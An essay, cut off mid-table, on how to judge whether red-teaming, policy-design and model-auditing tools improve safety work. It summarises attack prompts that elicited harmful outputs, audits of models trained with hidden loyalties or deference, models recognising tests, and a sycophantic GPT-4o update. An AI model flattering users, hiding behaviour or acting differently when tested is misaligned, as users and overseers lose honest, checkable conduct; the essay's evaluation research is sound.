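# How to tell whether alignment tools improve practitioners' safety work

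## What alignment tools are for and what "improvement" would mean

Organisations that develop or deploy AI models need people to find out how the models misbehave, write down how they should behave, and check for behaviour that nobody intended. An alignment tool is interactive software that helps with this work, named after AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act in line with what people want. The tools are meant for practitioners, people whose job includes testing, governing or auditing AI models. It is harder to tell whether a tool makes their work better than whether they like it, and the answer depends on what "better" means for each kind of work.

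### Three kinds of work

Red-teaming means trying to make a model misbehave in order to find its failures. *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (Park, Barreto and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for red-teaming a shopping assistant. In one example, the red-teamer poses as a customer whose mother cannot afford her medication and asks which supplements could control her blood sugar instead. If the assistant recommends a herbal product and implies that it treats the condition, it has failed in a way that could hurt someone. The red-teamer reads the reply, decides whether it counts as a failure, and writes it up.

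With only a chat window, the red-teamer has to invent every such customer alone. Park and colleagues' tool proposes three messages at a time, each with a named attack strategy and a one-sentence reason for trying it. After the conversation, it marks possible failures and drafts the report. In *PersonaTeaming* (Deng, Jha and colleagues, 2026), the red-teamer describes a person, and the tool rewrites test prompts as that person might put them. One participant described a product designer. The tool produced a prompt in which a designer who is tired of accessibility work asks for a speech against the needs of disabled people, and the model complied.

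A model policy is a set of written rules and guidelines for how a model should behave. *Policy Maps* (Lam, Bigham and colleagues, 2025) follows a fictional policy designer, Pam, who is responsible for a feature that summarises text. To keep the summaries from promoting medical products, Pam writes a rule that if a text contains both medical advice and an endorsement, the model should suppress the endorsement and add the source of the advice. The terms in such rules are hard to define precisely. When Pam defines another concept, "disputed territories", and looks at ten matching cases, some concern historical conflicts, so Pam narrows the definition to ongoing ones.

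Policy designers mostly work from discussions, documents and hand-picked examples, and tend to learn of a gap in their rules when a bug report arrives. Lam and colleagues' tool, Policy Projector, places recorded inputs and outputs on a two-dimensional map, with similar cases close together. The designer can see which clusters no rule covers, then try a draft rule on the cases it matches and read the changed outputs.

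A model audit is a systematic investigation of a model for hidden or unintended behaviour, in which the investigator doesn't know in advance what to look for. The model might defer to users when it should not, or hold a secret loyalty to a country that surfaces only in certain conversations. Asking the model directly doesn't reveal such behaviour. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) trained models to have problems like these and set an AI agent to find them. In plain chat, an auditor can only ask questions and read the replies. One auditing tool also lets the auditor write the first words of the model's answer, which the model then has to continue. Another gets the model to produce the user's next message instead of its own, which may bring out information that training has taught it to withhold as the assistant. Others read the model's internal activations, the numbers it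 computes on the way to an answer.

The vocabulary in the field is loose. Park and colleagues call their participants auditors, although the task they set was red-teaming.

### The chain of claims behind "this tool helps"

The sentence "this tool helps" packs together at least six claims:

1. Practitioners can use the tool.
2. They do use it.
3. Using it changes what they look for or decide.
4. They find more real problems.
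5. Somebody fixes the problems.
6. The released model is safer.

Medicine has a close precedent in the six levels that Fryback and Thornbury proposed in 1991 for judging diagnostic imaging. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) lists them in order as technical quality, diagnostic accuracy, effect on the doctor's thinking, effect on treatment, patients' outcomes, and effect on society. Each level is necessary but not sufficient. Most of the research stays at the lower levels, and *Diagnostic Excellence, Imaging Stewardship, and Re-establishing the Value Proposition in Radiology* (2026) warns that researchers often assume an accurate scan benefits patients, and that this assumption often fails.

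Alignment tools have the same gaps. People who can use a tool may still choose not to. *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure* (Ojewale, Steed and colleagues, 2024) catalogued 390 tools for auditing AI systems and drew on interviews with 35 practitioners, who often adapted existing tools or built their own. Even in Park and colleagues' study, where participants were there to try the software, 21 of 71 used none of the attack messages it proposed.

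Using a tool can also change how people search without much changing what they find. Park and colleagues' participants tried an average of 3.3 different attack strategies with assistance and 2.5 without. They each covered an average of 2.6 failure types with assistance and 2.4 without, a difference that could be due to chance. As a group, they covered every strategy and every failure type in both conditions, so the tool didn't reveal any type of failure the group would otherwise have missed. It did spread the strategies across more people, which may well be worth having.

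Sheshadri and colleagues found a similar problem when the auditor was an AI agent. Some tools produced good clues to the hidden behaviour when the researchers tested the tools alone, but the agent did no better with them than without them, which the researchers call the tool-to-agent gap. The agent used the tool too little, could not tell the clues from noise, or failed to turn the evidence into the right hypothesis.

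Somebody then has to act on the finding. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that flattered users, validated their doubts and fuelled their anger. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that some expert testers had said before the launch that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. But automated evaluations looked good and the small group of users who tried the update liked it, so OpenAI launched it, then began to withdraw it within days. The testers had not named sycophancy as the problem, so a tool that turned their unease into a count of sycophantic replies might have changed the decision, while one that only produced more unease probably would not have. The episode is also a reason to be wary of approval as evidence, since OpenAI launched the update largely because users liked it.

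Practitioners seem well aware of this part of the chain. Park and colleagues interviewed four, one of whom asked whether she could replay a successful attack under the same conditions after a fix. Another described a cycle of testing, fixing and rerunning. Ojewale and colleagues found many tools for evaluating systems but far fewer for communicating results or pressing for changes.

The last claim, that the released model is safer, can be true even if the tool contributed little. In its September 2026 safety overview of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI describes rerunning jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) from earlier rounds of testing. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. This is evidence about the model, but it doesn't show how much the red-teamers' software contributed,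 because OpenAI had changed many things, from the pre-training data to the grading of answers during reinforcement learning. To find out, a company would have to develop the same model twice, once with the tool and once without.

The chain fits policy design if "real problems" means gaps in the rules or rules with the wrong scope, and fixing them means that the model follows the better rule. The chain leaves out some gains. A tool is also an improvement if it helps people find the same failures in half the time or spares them distress. Deng and colleagues' participants were more willing to push into harmful territory when they wrote about an invented character than when they wrote as "I"; one of them said that the first person felt too close. Showing gains like these takes evidence other than a count of failures.

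### Usability, efficacy, effectiveness and uplift

Three similar-sounding words describe how far along the chain a piece of evidence reaches. *A Scoping Study of Evaluation Practices for Responsible AI Tools* (Berman, Goyal and Madaio, 2024) takes these distinctions partly from education and medicine. It found that most published evaluations deal with usability.

Usability is how easily the intended users can operate a tool. If a practitioner finishes a task without getting lost, that is evidence only of usability.

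Efficacy is whether a tool can produce the desired result under favourable, controlled conditions. Effectiveness is whether using it causes the desired result in ordinary work, with deadlines, colleagues and a product team that may not listen. Berman and colleagues phrase the efficacy question as "can the RAI tool work?" (RAI stands for responsible AI) and the effectiveness question as "when used, is the RAI tool impactful?" A laboratory session may resemble a practitioner's individual work closely enough to show whether that person can operate the software. It is much less like the collaborative process in which teams build and release a model, so it can provide good evidence of usability but poor evidence of effectiveness.

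Both efficacy and effectiveness call for a comparison. The baseline is what people or agents achieve without the tool, or with a simpler one. Uplift is the difference that the tool makes to a measured result:

uplift = result with the tool − result at the baseline

Park and colleagues' figures for attack strategies thus give an uplift of 3.3 − 2.5 = 0.8 strategies per person. That number means little without the baseline, which in their study was the same interface without the AI assistance. A tool can show a large uplift over an empty chat window and none over a one-page list of good example attacks, and only the second comparison should matter to a team that already has the list. The choice of measure matters as much, because people can try more strategies without finding more failures.

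### Three kinds of validity

Internal validity is how well a study shows that the tool, and nothing else, caused the difference. Deng and colleagues had every participant complete three sessions in the same order: writing attack prompts by hand, working from a menu of risk categories and attack styles, and using personas. By the last session, participants had practised for about twenty minutes and seen a range of attacks, and they may also have been tired. Good results in that session could have come from the personas or from the practice, as Deng and colleagues point out. Park and colleagues avoided this problem by having 35 people start without assistance and 36 start with it.

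External validity is how far a result holds for other people, models, tasks and organisations. Park and colleagues' study has the weaker external validity, at least for anyone choosing software for a professional team. Its 71 participants were students on a single university course, most of whom had never red-teamed anything, and they had twelve minutes in each condition. Suggested attacks could plausibly help a beginner a lot and an expert very little. Park and colleagues chose students deliberately because the tool is also meant for ordinary users, and the result generalises better to that group.

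Construct validity is whether a measure captures what it is meant to capture. Red-teaming studies commonly report the attack success rate, the share of test prompts that produce the targeted failure. In Park and colleagues' study, participants decided what counted as a success, and in the assisted condition they could see the software's verdict when they decided. A higher rate could therefore mean that their attacks were better or that they had become more willing to call a reply a failure. Park and colleagues recommend that future studies have experts judge the conversations without knowing which condition they came from, which could distinguish between these explanations.

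Improving one kind of validity often weakens another. A study inside a working team is closer to the situation that matters, but people change projects, talk to one another and drop out, which makes the cause of any difference harder to identify.

### Why the question is hard to answer here

Few practitioners are available to study. Deng and colleagues write that recruiting people from industry with red-teaming experience "proved extremely difficult". They found eleven through their own networks, but eleven is too few to tell most real differences from chance. Lam and colleagues recruited twelve people, all at Apple. They explain that few companies deploy large language models and that those companies generally keep outsiders away from safety work. The profession is also young. Ten of the twelve had worked on generative AI safety policy for less than a year, so even studies of experts include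 people who are still learning the job.

Much of the work is confidential. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) relies on 22 interviews, partly because industry red-teaming often happens in proprietary or confidential settings that the researchers could not observe directly. Interviews provide people's accounts of their work, which can be tidier than the work was. Confidentiality makes the later claims in the chain the hardest to check, since usually only the company knows whether a finding led to a fix.

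Nobody has a complete list of a model's flaws, either. The natural score for a tool would be the share of problems it helps people find:

share found = real problems found ÷ all real problems in the model

The total number of failures is unknown, because a language model can receive any text and its possible behaviours have no boundary. A team that finds five failures without a tool and ten with it may have gone from finding half of them to finding all of them, or from one per cent to two. Radiologists can often check a scan against a biopsy, but there is no comparable reference for a model that nobody has tampered with. Some researchers therefore plant problems in models, accepting that these may differ from problems that arise on their own.

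Finally, both the models and the tools change within months. Anthropic released Petri, an open-source tool that runs automated test conversations with a model, in October 2025. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026), published in January, added 70 scenarios and measures to stop models from recognising that they are under test. In May, Anthropic presented a third version, with an add-on for more realistic tests, and handed development to the nonprofit Meridian Labs. A careful trial of the first version could easily have been published after the third version came out.

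Park and colleagues changed their tool partway through their research. The 71 participants used a version built mainly for single-message attacks, and the researchers extended it to longer conversations before interviewing practitioners. The tool also runs on an AI model, so replacing that model can alter the results. Recorded failures may fall because the shopping assistant has improved or because the component that flags failures has changed. Berman and colleagues accept that experiments are poorly suited to software that keeps changing, but they don't see this as a reason to abandon experiments. Education researchers run trials in schools even though schools change policies and lose pupils partway through.

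## The HCI debate over how to evaluate tools

Researchers in human-computer interaction (HCI) study how people use computers and how to design software for them. In the 2000s, they argued over whether a new tool needs an experiment, and how soon. The debate was often about toolkits, which are software for building other interactive software. Toolkits, like alignment tools, are hard to evaluate because their users are specialists doing open-ended work that no single task can represent. In some of the best-known HCI papers on the subject, researchers warn against demanding experiments too soon. Researchers who review tools for responsible AI have nearly the opposite complaint, that hardly anyone has shown the tools to have an effect.

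### Olsen's usability trap

In *Evaluating User Interface Systems Research* (2007), Dan Olsen described a "usability trap" in which researchers who build complex systems feel obliged to run a usability experiment, even a flawed one, to get published. These experiments rest on assumptions that complex systems rarely meet. In *Evaluation Strategies for HCI Toolkit Research* (2018), Ledo, Houben and colleagues list three of them: people can walk up to the software and use it, they can all do the same standardised task, and the problem is small enough to test.

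Model auditing strains all three. Reading a display of a model's internal activations takes practice. Two good auditors given the same model may investigate different suspicions. A search for hidden behaviour may take days, which is a lot to ask of a volunteer. Researchers could shorten the task to half an hour by telling participants roughly what to look for, but that would remove the hardest part of the audit.

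Olsen also warned against what he called the fatal flaw fallacy. A small research team can't build something as complete as a commercial product, so a critic who looks for a missing feature will always find one. A missing feature is weak evidence about whether the idea behind the system is good.

His alternative was to start with the claim and state which situations, tasks and users it covers. For Park and colleagues' red-teaming tool, the users might be beginners, the task might be to find harmful advice from a shopping assistant, and the situation might be a short session alone at a computer. Evidence for that claim wouldn't support a claim about experienced staff testing a coding agent the week before its release.

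Olsen then set out the kinds of claim that a researcher might make for a new system:

- The problem is important, because the users, tasks and situations matter enough to justify the work.
- Nobody has solved the problem before. In that case a single success is informative, and there may be no older tool to compare with.
- The solution is general. A red-teaming tool that works on coding agents as well as shopping assistants has a stronger claim than one that works only on shopping assistants.
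- The tool reduces "solution viscosity", the effort it takes to try out and change possible solutions. It may do so through flexibility (quick changes), expressive leverage (getting more done while specifying less) or expressive match (stating a choice in terms close to the problem). A colour picker, for example, is a better match for choosing a colour than a box for typing its numerical code.
- New people can take part. Interface builders, for instance, opened interface design to artists.
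- The tool has power in combination, because its parts work well with one another and with other software.
- The approach scales up to large problems.

Researchers can argue for most of these claims without recruiting participants, which makes the criteria practical but also easy to abuse. Ledo and colleagues warn that researchers may interpret a criterion so loosely that their own toolkit meets it, or discuss only the criteria that suit them. Some of the claims can be tested. Olsen suggested giving people a flawed design and seeing whether they repair it more easily with a tool that has good expressive match than with one that has a poor match.

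Olsen's criteria cover what people can build and how easily, but not whether they reach the right judgement about a model, which is what most alignment tools are meant to help with. For example, a tool with high expressive leverage lets a policy designer write a rule quickly, even if the rule is a bad one.

### Greenberg and Buxton on testing too early

Greenberg and Buxton (2008) argued more bluntly against routine testing in *Usability Evaluation Considered Harmful (Some of the Time)*. Both had practised and advocated usability evaluation for decades and still thought it would be the right method "more often than not", but they objected to using it automatically.

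Greenberg and Buxton worried mainly about early designs. They distinguish a sketch, a rough design for exploring an idea, from a prototype, which approximates a finished product. A sketch can be working software, so people easily mistake it for a prototype and test it as one. Most usability methods are designed to find problems, and an early design has many, while its benefits are harder to measure. After such a test, the team may drop the idea, or fix its faults one at a time and end up with a polished version of a mediocre design, having never tried the alternatives. They recommend that designers generate several competing ideas and criticise them before they start testing.

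Suppose the first version of a tool for searching a model's activations is slow and labels its findings in cryptic terms. Auditors would probably do better with a plain chat window, which they already know how to use. That result would hold for this version, but it would be a poor reason to give up on searching activations.

Greenberg and Buxton also distinguish usability from usefulness, following Thomas Landauer's book *The Trouble with Computers*. Usability tests typically measure whether people complete a task, how long they take and how satisfied they are, but not whether the task was worth doing. Shops have sold highly usable products that nobody needed, and people flocked to the early web even though many of its sites were very hard to use. A red-teaming tool that produced clear reports of only those failures the team already knew about would easily pass a usability test.

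Greenberg and Buxton support the argument with famous inventions. When Guglielmo Marconi tested transatlantic radio in 1901, he had to raise the antenna with balloons and could barely hear three clicks. Ivan Sutherland's Sketchpad, a drawing program from 1963, had many switches and a poor display, and nobody evaluated it. Douglas Engelbart designed his NLS system, which he demonstrated in 1968, for highly trained office workers, so a usability test would have studied the wrong people doing the wrong tasks. All of these inventions succeeded, and Greenberg and Buxton list no bad ideas that a test would have stopped, so their examples show that early tests can mislead but not how often they do.

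Their criticism of HCI experiments as science has held up better than their argument about timing, and does not depend on it. Researchers who compare a new technique with an old one tend, often without noticing, to set up a situation that favours the new one. Such a study is an existence proof, showing that the technique wins in at least one case. This is weak evidence, because an inventor can nearly always find such a case. Passing a risky test, one that the technique could easily fail, is stronger evidence. Park and colleagues' comparison was risky in this sense because their tool could fail to widen the range of failures people found, and it largely did fail.

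Replication would help, but Greenberg and Buxton report that reviewers tended to dismiss it as work already done. The field therefore demanded a first evaluation, which was usually weak, and then discouraged later ones that could have been stronger. In Greenberg and Buxton's experience, researchers also chose controlled studies because reviewers liked them, and then looked for problems to fit the method. Greenberg and Buxton cite Louise Barkhuus and Jennifer Rode's analysis of 24 years of papers from CHI, the main HCI conference, which found that about 70% of the evaluations in recent papers were quantitative.

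Instead of a blanket requirement, they suggest that authors explain why they designed a system as they did, what else they considered and what problems they expect. They also recommend the critique used in architecture schools, where a designer presents unfinished work to a group that questions it. They consider an existence proof acceptable for something really new, but want risky tests for modest variations on established ideas. Shumin Zhai had defended evaluation in 2003, in reply to an earlier attack on it by Henry Lieberman. He argued that the existing methods were flawed but better than nothing.

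Part of the disagreement comes from the word "usability". Greenberg and Buxton count controlled experiments as usability evaluation, along with laboratory observation and inspection by experts. *User Studies and Usability Evaluations* (MacKenzie, 2015) instead treats experiments and usability evaluation as separate methods and contrasts them on six features. Greenberg and Buxton would call an experiment that measures whether red-teamers find more failures with a tool a usability evaluation. In the terms defined earlier, it tests efficacy. Their warnings about favourable tasks and immature software apply to the experiment under either label. Their point that a tool can be usable but useless doesn't apply, provided that the failures are worth finding.

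### What 68 toolkit papers used as evidence

To see how researchers evaluate toolkits in practice, Ledo and colleagues took 58 papers published since 2000 at major HCI venues, added ten influential ones from elsewhere, and sorted the evidence into four strategies. Most papers combined several strategies, so the counts overlap. For heuristics, the figure below counts the papers that they name as having applied one of two published sets.

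| Strategy | Papers out of 68 | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | 66 | The toolkit can produce these examples | Whether anyone besides its makers could or would produce them |
| Usage study | 35 | These people can do these tasks, and where they struggle | Other tasks, other users and everyday work |
| Technical benchmark | 18 | Speed, accuracy or capacity | What the toolkit is like to use, and whether the extra speed matters |
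| Heuristics | 8 named | Where the design follows or breaks known principles | Whether an independent judge would agree |

Demonstrations were the only evidence in 19 papers. A demonstration usually consists of a few examples, some new and some recreating earlier systems to show that the toolkit makes them easier to build. Five papers had case studies of larger projects, which are more convincing because the toolkit's makers didn't choose the project's requirements. For a red-teaming tool, the equivalent of a demonstration is a transcript in which the tool leads to a serious failure. The transcript proves that somebody using the tool found the failure, but it doesn't show how many other attempts found nothing, or whether a person with only a chat window would have found the same failure sooner.

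Usage studies bring in people from outside the team. In a first-use study, participants try the tool on set tasks. In a comparison, they do some of the work with an older tool or none. Researchers may also walk people through the tool and ask whether they would want it, to gauge its usefulness without making anyone struggle with unfinished software. Some studies let people take the tool away for a week or so. Even then, conditions are easier than in ordinary life, because participants get instructions, equipment and direct access to the tool's creators. Participants are often students, and researchers tend to assume that if students can manage, professionals can too. Ledo and colleagues warn that results may not transfer.

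Technical benchmarks compare the software with a threshold or a competitor. For example, several toolkits that track people's movements are meant to run at 30 frames a second. If an alignment tool has a classifier that flags harmful replies, its makers should report how often the classifier agrees with human raters, since a poor classifier would undermine everything else. But good agreement doesn't mean that a red-teamer using the flags will find more harmful replies.

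Heuristic evaluation means checking a tool's design against rules of thumb, such as Olsen's criteria. It takes little effort and needs no participants. In the papers Ledo and colleagues surveyed, heuristics always accompanied other evidence. None of the papers brought in outside evaluators, and the people checking the toolkit had usually built it.

Ledo and colleagues strongly favour demonstrations, which they consider the most complete evidence that a toolkit meets the goals of toolkit research, such as making systems quicker to build or letting new people build them. In their view, narrow usability studies "at best play only a minor role" in establishing whether a toolkit is new or important. They suggest that authors ask what a paper would lose if the evaluation were removed.

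Their conclusion deserves some caution because, as they point out, they all build toolkits. Greenberg is one of them. Their conclusion is also about toolkits, and when the claim is that people can now build a certain kind of application, an example application is excellent evidence. Alignment tools are usually claimed to help people find more problems or write better rules, which an example can only illustrate. Lam and colleagues did well to evaluate Policy Projector with both a worked scenario to show what the tool does and sessions with practitioners to see whether they could use it.

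### Berman and colleagues on responsible AI tools

Responsible AI tools help people find and reduce ethical problems while developing an AI system. They include software that checks whether a model treats different groups unfairly, as well as checklists and workshop guides. Among the kinds of tools for which someone has reviewed the evidence, they are the most similar to alignment tools.

In late 2022, Berman and colleagues collected 243 tools from earlier reviews and a search of the ACM Digital Library. They removed 98, including 35 mathematical methods too technical to use directly, 17 sets of general principles, and seven tools that they could no longer find or that required a commercial licence. They chose 27 of the remaining 145 that varied in type, maker and stage of development, and read 37 publications about them.

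Only four of the 37 discuss effectiveness directly, and not all four test it. Two report on the "initial effectiveness" of workshop guides, one in a classroom and the other in a series of pilot workshops. Another asserts that its guide benefits society because it is effective at getting people to explore ethical questions. The fourth only observes that user-focused measures miss part of what makes a project succeed. Berman and colleagues selected for variety, so these figures don't represent all responsible AI tools, and companies may have run evaluations they never published. Still, someone choosing among the 27 tools would have found almost nothing public on whether they work.

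The review describes four patterns. The most basic is the focus on usability, which can be misleading when a tool is meant to change how people work. Many of these tools should make developers stop and reconsider, and a tool that does so may feel slower and more annoying. One publication compared an automated tool with an interactive one and found that automation saved time but could leave people with a poorer understanding because they explored less.

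Evaluators also treat a good fit with existing work as a virtue. They want tools that busy people can use without reading the documentation or writing much code. But people build responsible AI tools because existing ways of working don't produce responsible systems. If a company leaves two days for testing before a launch, a red-teaming tool that fits into those two days may help less than one that helps the team argue for two weeks.

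Berman and colleagues also object to claims of "real world" realism, which evaluators make for studies that copy only a few features of practice. One study's "realistic setting" was a programming notebook in which individual data scientists explored a public dataset from the 1994 US census. Other studies recruited people with the right job titles, often through the researchers' own contacts or inside a single company. These choices may be sensible, but the label obscures them. Readers need to know whether a study reproduced the job's time limit, usual computer and colleagues, or only its data.

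Finally, most studies look at one person using one tool, although teams develop AI. In one study, participants played the role of their team's decision-maker and reviewed a notebook containing a teammate's analysis. Their only teamwork was reading, so the study left out situations such as a manager not giving anyone time to use the tool or a colleague disputing the finding.

### Borrowing from education and medicine

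Berman and colleagues look to education and medicine for standards for evidence of effectiveness. In the United States, the Department of Education's research institute set up the What Works Clearinghouse, which judges evaluations of school programmes against a common standard and publishes the results. A head teacher can use it to check how good the evidence for a reading programme is, but nothing comparable exists for responsible AI tools.

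They suggest that evaluators begin with a theory of change, a series of causal statements about how using the tool should lead to its goal. Their example is a form for documenting datasets. Its makers might reason that developers will use datasets only for suitable purposes if dataset creators record the right facts and developers read the form before choosing a dataset. An evaluator can test each condition. Writing the conditions down also reveals other influences, such as how much the person filling in the form knows, or whether the developer has other datasets to choose from. The six claims behind "this tool helps" amount to a theory of change for alignment tools.

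They describe randomised trials, which in this field might compare teams that receive a tool with similar teams that don't. Where random assignment is impossible, researchers can use quasi-experiments, such as comparing how two groups change over the same period when only one adopts the tool. They also recommend studies of whole teams at several organisations, and detailed reports of who took part and under what conditions, so readers can judge whether the setting resembles their own. Researchers could register their hypotheses in advance to stop themselves from inventing a prediction after seeing the data.

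Berman and colleagues acknowledge that the field has no agreed measures of whether development has become more responsible, and no agreement on what a control group should be. Critics in education complain that measures of learning can turn into measures of skill at taking tests, and measures of responsible development could go wrong in a similar way. Where too many influences are at work to isolate a tool's effect, Berman and colleagues suggest the more modest aim of observing which conditions, such as a team's culture or its attitude to risk, seem to go with effective use. That would help a company decide how to introduce a tool, but it would not answer the causal question that motivated the proposal.

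### What later reviews found

Two later reviews point the same way. Kuehnert, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *The "Who", "What", and "How" of Responsible AI Governance*, examined 226 responsible AI tools and found that 82 of them, or 36.3%, came with any evidence of validation. That is a generous count, because it includes hypothetical case studies and tests of the software's code. Model cards, the widely used summaries of what a model is for and where it fails, qualified on the strength of two hypothetical cases. The other 144 tools came with nothing. (The paper prints 151, but its own percentage fits 144.)

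Kuehnert and colleagues' 36.3% doesn't mean that practice improved after Berman and colleagues' four in 37, because Berman and colleagues counted discussions of effectiveness, whereas Kuehnert and colleagues counted any check at all, in a different set of tools. Kuehnert and colleagues also looked only at what a tool's makers reported, so they may have missed later independent tests. They still worry because busy organisations are unlikely to search for those tests, and may take "a false sense of assurance" from a tool that nobody has checked.

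*From Reflection to Repair* (Reynolds-Cuéllar, Wong-Villacres and colleagues, 2026) reviews 59 publications on tools that help people document datasets. A few had studied whether the tools make people reflect, but most gave little empirical evidence that the tools achieve their purpose. For 30 of 51 tools, the publications didn't mention involving users or other affected people in the design. The tools' makers also tended to leave the work to individuals, while assuming they could get pay records and other information that only their institution has. Creating a template for FactSheets, one of these tools, can take between six and 24 hours. Reynolds-Cuéllar and colleagues conclude that researchers should pause making new documentation tools and study why organisations don't use the existing ones.

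These reviews agree with Berman and colleagues that evidence is scarce, and the 2026 review also confirms the tendency to think of individuals instead of institutions. They aren't fully independent, since they cover some of the same well-known tools and Kuehnert and colleagues build openly on the earlier work. None of the three reviews focuses on alignment tools, so they offer at most a reasonable expectation of what such a review would find.

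### How far matching the method to the claim settles the dispute

The HCI critics and Berman and colleagues are closer than they seem on a quick reading, which suggests that the critics want fewer experiments and Berman and colleagues want more. Greenberg and Buxton describe products that are usable but useless, and Berman and colleagues find the same problem in responsible AI, where evaluators show only that people can operate a tool. Both groups say that the evaluation method should follow from the claim, as do Olsen and Ledo and colleagues. Berman and colleagues cite the HCI critics with approval and accept that a narrow focus on evaluation could suppress innovation.

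The conflict over timing mostly disappears once each claim about a tool is matched to the evidence it needs. For example, when a tool that suggests attacks to red-teamers is still a rough sketch, its makers can claim that the idea is worth pursuing, and a few examples and a critique by experienced red-teamers are good evidence for that. Once the tool runs reliably, they can claim that red-teamers can use it, and they should watch some try. If they claim that it helps people find more failures, they need a comparison, preferably a risky one against a strong baseline. If they claim that it leads companies to fix more problems, they need a study inside companies. Greenberg and Buxton would have no reason to object to the last two studies, and Berman and colleagues don't ask for a randomised trial of a sketch.

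Matching the method to the claim works less well as a rule for a whole field, because each author can follow it by claiming very little. If every team that builds a red-teaming tool claims only that participants could use it, and supports that with a decent usability study, then every paper is sound but nobody learns whether the tools help. Berman and colleagues note that the gaps they describe lie in the field's collective practice and that no single publication has all of them. Closing such gaps takes someone with a reason to test the larger claim, and the tool's inventor may not have one. Berman and colleagues therefore call for shared standards and outside funding as well as better papers.

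It is also unclear when a tool stops being a sketch. The HCI papers contain no test for this, and a developer can always say that the next version will be better. Greenberg and Buxton's examples took years or decades to mature. Alignment tools don't get that long, because a company may use one on a model it plans to release next month. People are then relying on the tool, however rough its makers consider it, and it seems fair to ask for evidence in proportion to that reliance. Deciding how much evidence to ask for is part of deciding whether to adopt the tool.

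The two sides also disagree about convenience, and matching methods to claims doesn't settle that disagreement. Ledo and colleagues include integration with current practices and "paths of least resistance" to good solutions among the goals of a toolkit. Berman and colleagues suspect that a tool may change nothing if it doesn't disrupt how people work. Either could be right about a given alignment tool. Software that drafts the report of a failure removes a chore that there is little reason to keep. Software that decides whether a reply counts as a failure removes some of the red-teamer's own thinking, but a study that measured only time and satisfaction would record both as improvements.

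The deepest disagreement is over whether a tool's popularity counts as evidence that it is good. Ledo and colleagues point to D3, a toolkit for making charts on the web, whose creators wrote that its true test would be "in user adoption". D3 was widely adopted, and this was a fair test because people who make a chart can see whether it came out right, and would have switched if the toolkit had been bad. But people who use a red-teaming or auditing tool can't see the failures they missed, so a tool that misses many can remain popular for years, and its users may release a model with more confidence than they would have had without it.

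## First-use studies with practitioners

Researchers most often test an alignment tool by watching practitioners use it for the first time. In a session of about an hour, the researcher explains the tool, and the practitioner works on a task while thinking aloud, which means saying what they are trying to do, what they expect to happen and what confuses them. An interview follows, often with a short survey. This is a light form of what Ledo and colleagues call a usage study. It suits a field with few experts because a researcher can learn a lot from ten sessions.

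*Supporting Human-AI Collaboration in Auditing LLMs with LLMs* (Rastogi, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023) reports this kind of study of AdaTest++, a tool in which one language model proposes tests and a person decides whether another model has failed them. Six employees of a technology company, including engineers and project managers, each audited a commercial model for 30 minutes. They found an average of 0.83 failures a minute. Rastogi and colleagues call this comparable to earlier studies, in which people using the original AdaTest found 0.6 to 2 failures a minute. But those people had simpler tasks and were given some tests to start from, so we can't tell from these figures whether the new version was better.

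Two later studies, both involving researchers at Apple, recruited people who do safety work for a living.

### Policy Projector

Policy Projector, Lam and colleagues' tool for writing model policies, is built from cases, concepts and rules. A case is one recorded input and the model's output. The software converts the text of each output into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning, then reduces the list to two coordinates that place the case on the map.

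A concept is a name, such as "Medical Advice", with a plain-language definition and optionally some example cases. A language model reads each case, decides whether it fits the definition and gives a one-sentence reason. Rules link concepts to actions, so when a case matches certain concepts, the tool can block the output, put a warning in front of it, suppress a concept or add one. To suppress a concept, the tool trains a small adjustment to the internal workings of an open model, Llama 3 8B, from as few as three to five examples. Training takes about 24 seconds, so a designer can try a rule and read the results in the same sitting.

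The 12 participants wrote rules for an imaginary feature that summarises emails and text messages. Lam and colleagues loaded the tool with 400 messages from human red-teamers and a summary of each. The 60-minute session began with a tutorial. Participants then spent five minutes using a web page to look for gaps in a safety taxonomy they had all seen at work (a list of harm categories with definitions and examples). They spent five minutes looking for more gaps with the map and five writing a rule. They then had 20 minutes to use the tool as they liked and ten for the survey and interview.

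With the web page, four of the 12 participants found no gaps, and the other eight drew on incidents from their own work. With the map, all 12 found gaps they hadn't mentioned before. They wrote 24 policies. They worked with 43 concepts, 12 from the taxonomy and 31 of their own, 19 of which ended up in a policy. One participant wanted summaries of violent threats to carry a warning but not be blocked, because the recipient needs to know about the threat. In the survey, 11 of the 12 rated the tool helpful for writing policy.

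These figures show that participants produced 24 policies, but nobody judged whether the policies were any good. Lam and colleagues asked participants to write from their personal perspective so that they would feel free to experiment. That was a sensible way to see what the tool can express, but the count may include policies their employer would never want.

Lam and colleagues also tested the software separately. They took ten of the participants' concepts and 30 cases for each, and one author labelled all 300 by hand. The classifier agreed with 85.8% of the labels. It found 99.2% of the cases the author considered a match, but only 67.2% of the cases it flagged were matches, so a designer would have to discard about one in three. The 99.2% is probably too high, because the test included most of the messages the classifier flagged (an average of 12.5 out of 400 per concept) but only about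 one in 20 of the rest, where any missed matches would be.

A test of the tool's suggested concepts was less encouraging. Lam and colleagues hid eight of the 18 categories in a public red-teaming dataset and checked whether the tool would propose them. A single run recovered 40% of them on average, and three runs together recovered 72.5%. The tool repeatedly missed some categories, including "adult content". One participant had praised the suggestions for helping the team "see our own blindspots", but the suggestions can also miss categories, and a user would have no easy way of noticing this.

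### PersonaTeaming

Deng and colleagues first tested the idea behind PersonaTeaming without human red-teamers. They started from RainbowPlus, a program that rewrites a stock of harmful requests using a list of risk categories and attack styles. They added a persona to the rewriting step and ran up to 150 requests against six models from the GPT, Gemini and Qwen families. Some runs used one of four personas written by the researchers, while in others a language model invented a persona to suit each request.

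| Persona | Attack success rate | Diversity of prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None (RainbowPlus alone) | 0.153 | 0.592 |
| Expert: political strategist | about 0.21 | 0.553 |
| Expert: historical revisionist | 0.257 | 0.580 |
| Ordinary user: stay-at-home mother | 0.143 | 0.565 |
| Ordinary user: yoga instructor | 0.133 | 0.633 |
| Generated experts | 0.223 | 0.632 |
| Generated ordinary users | 0.160 | 0.670 |

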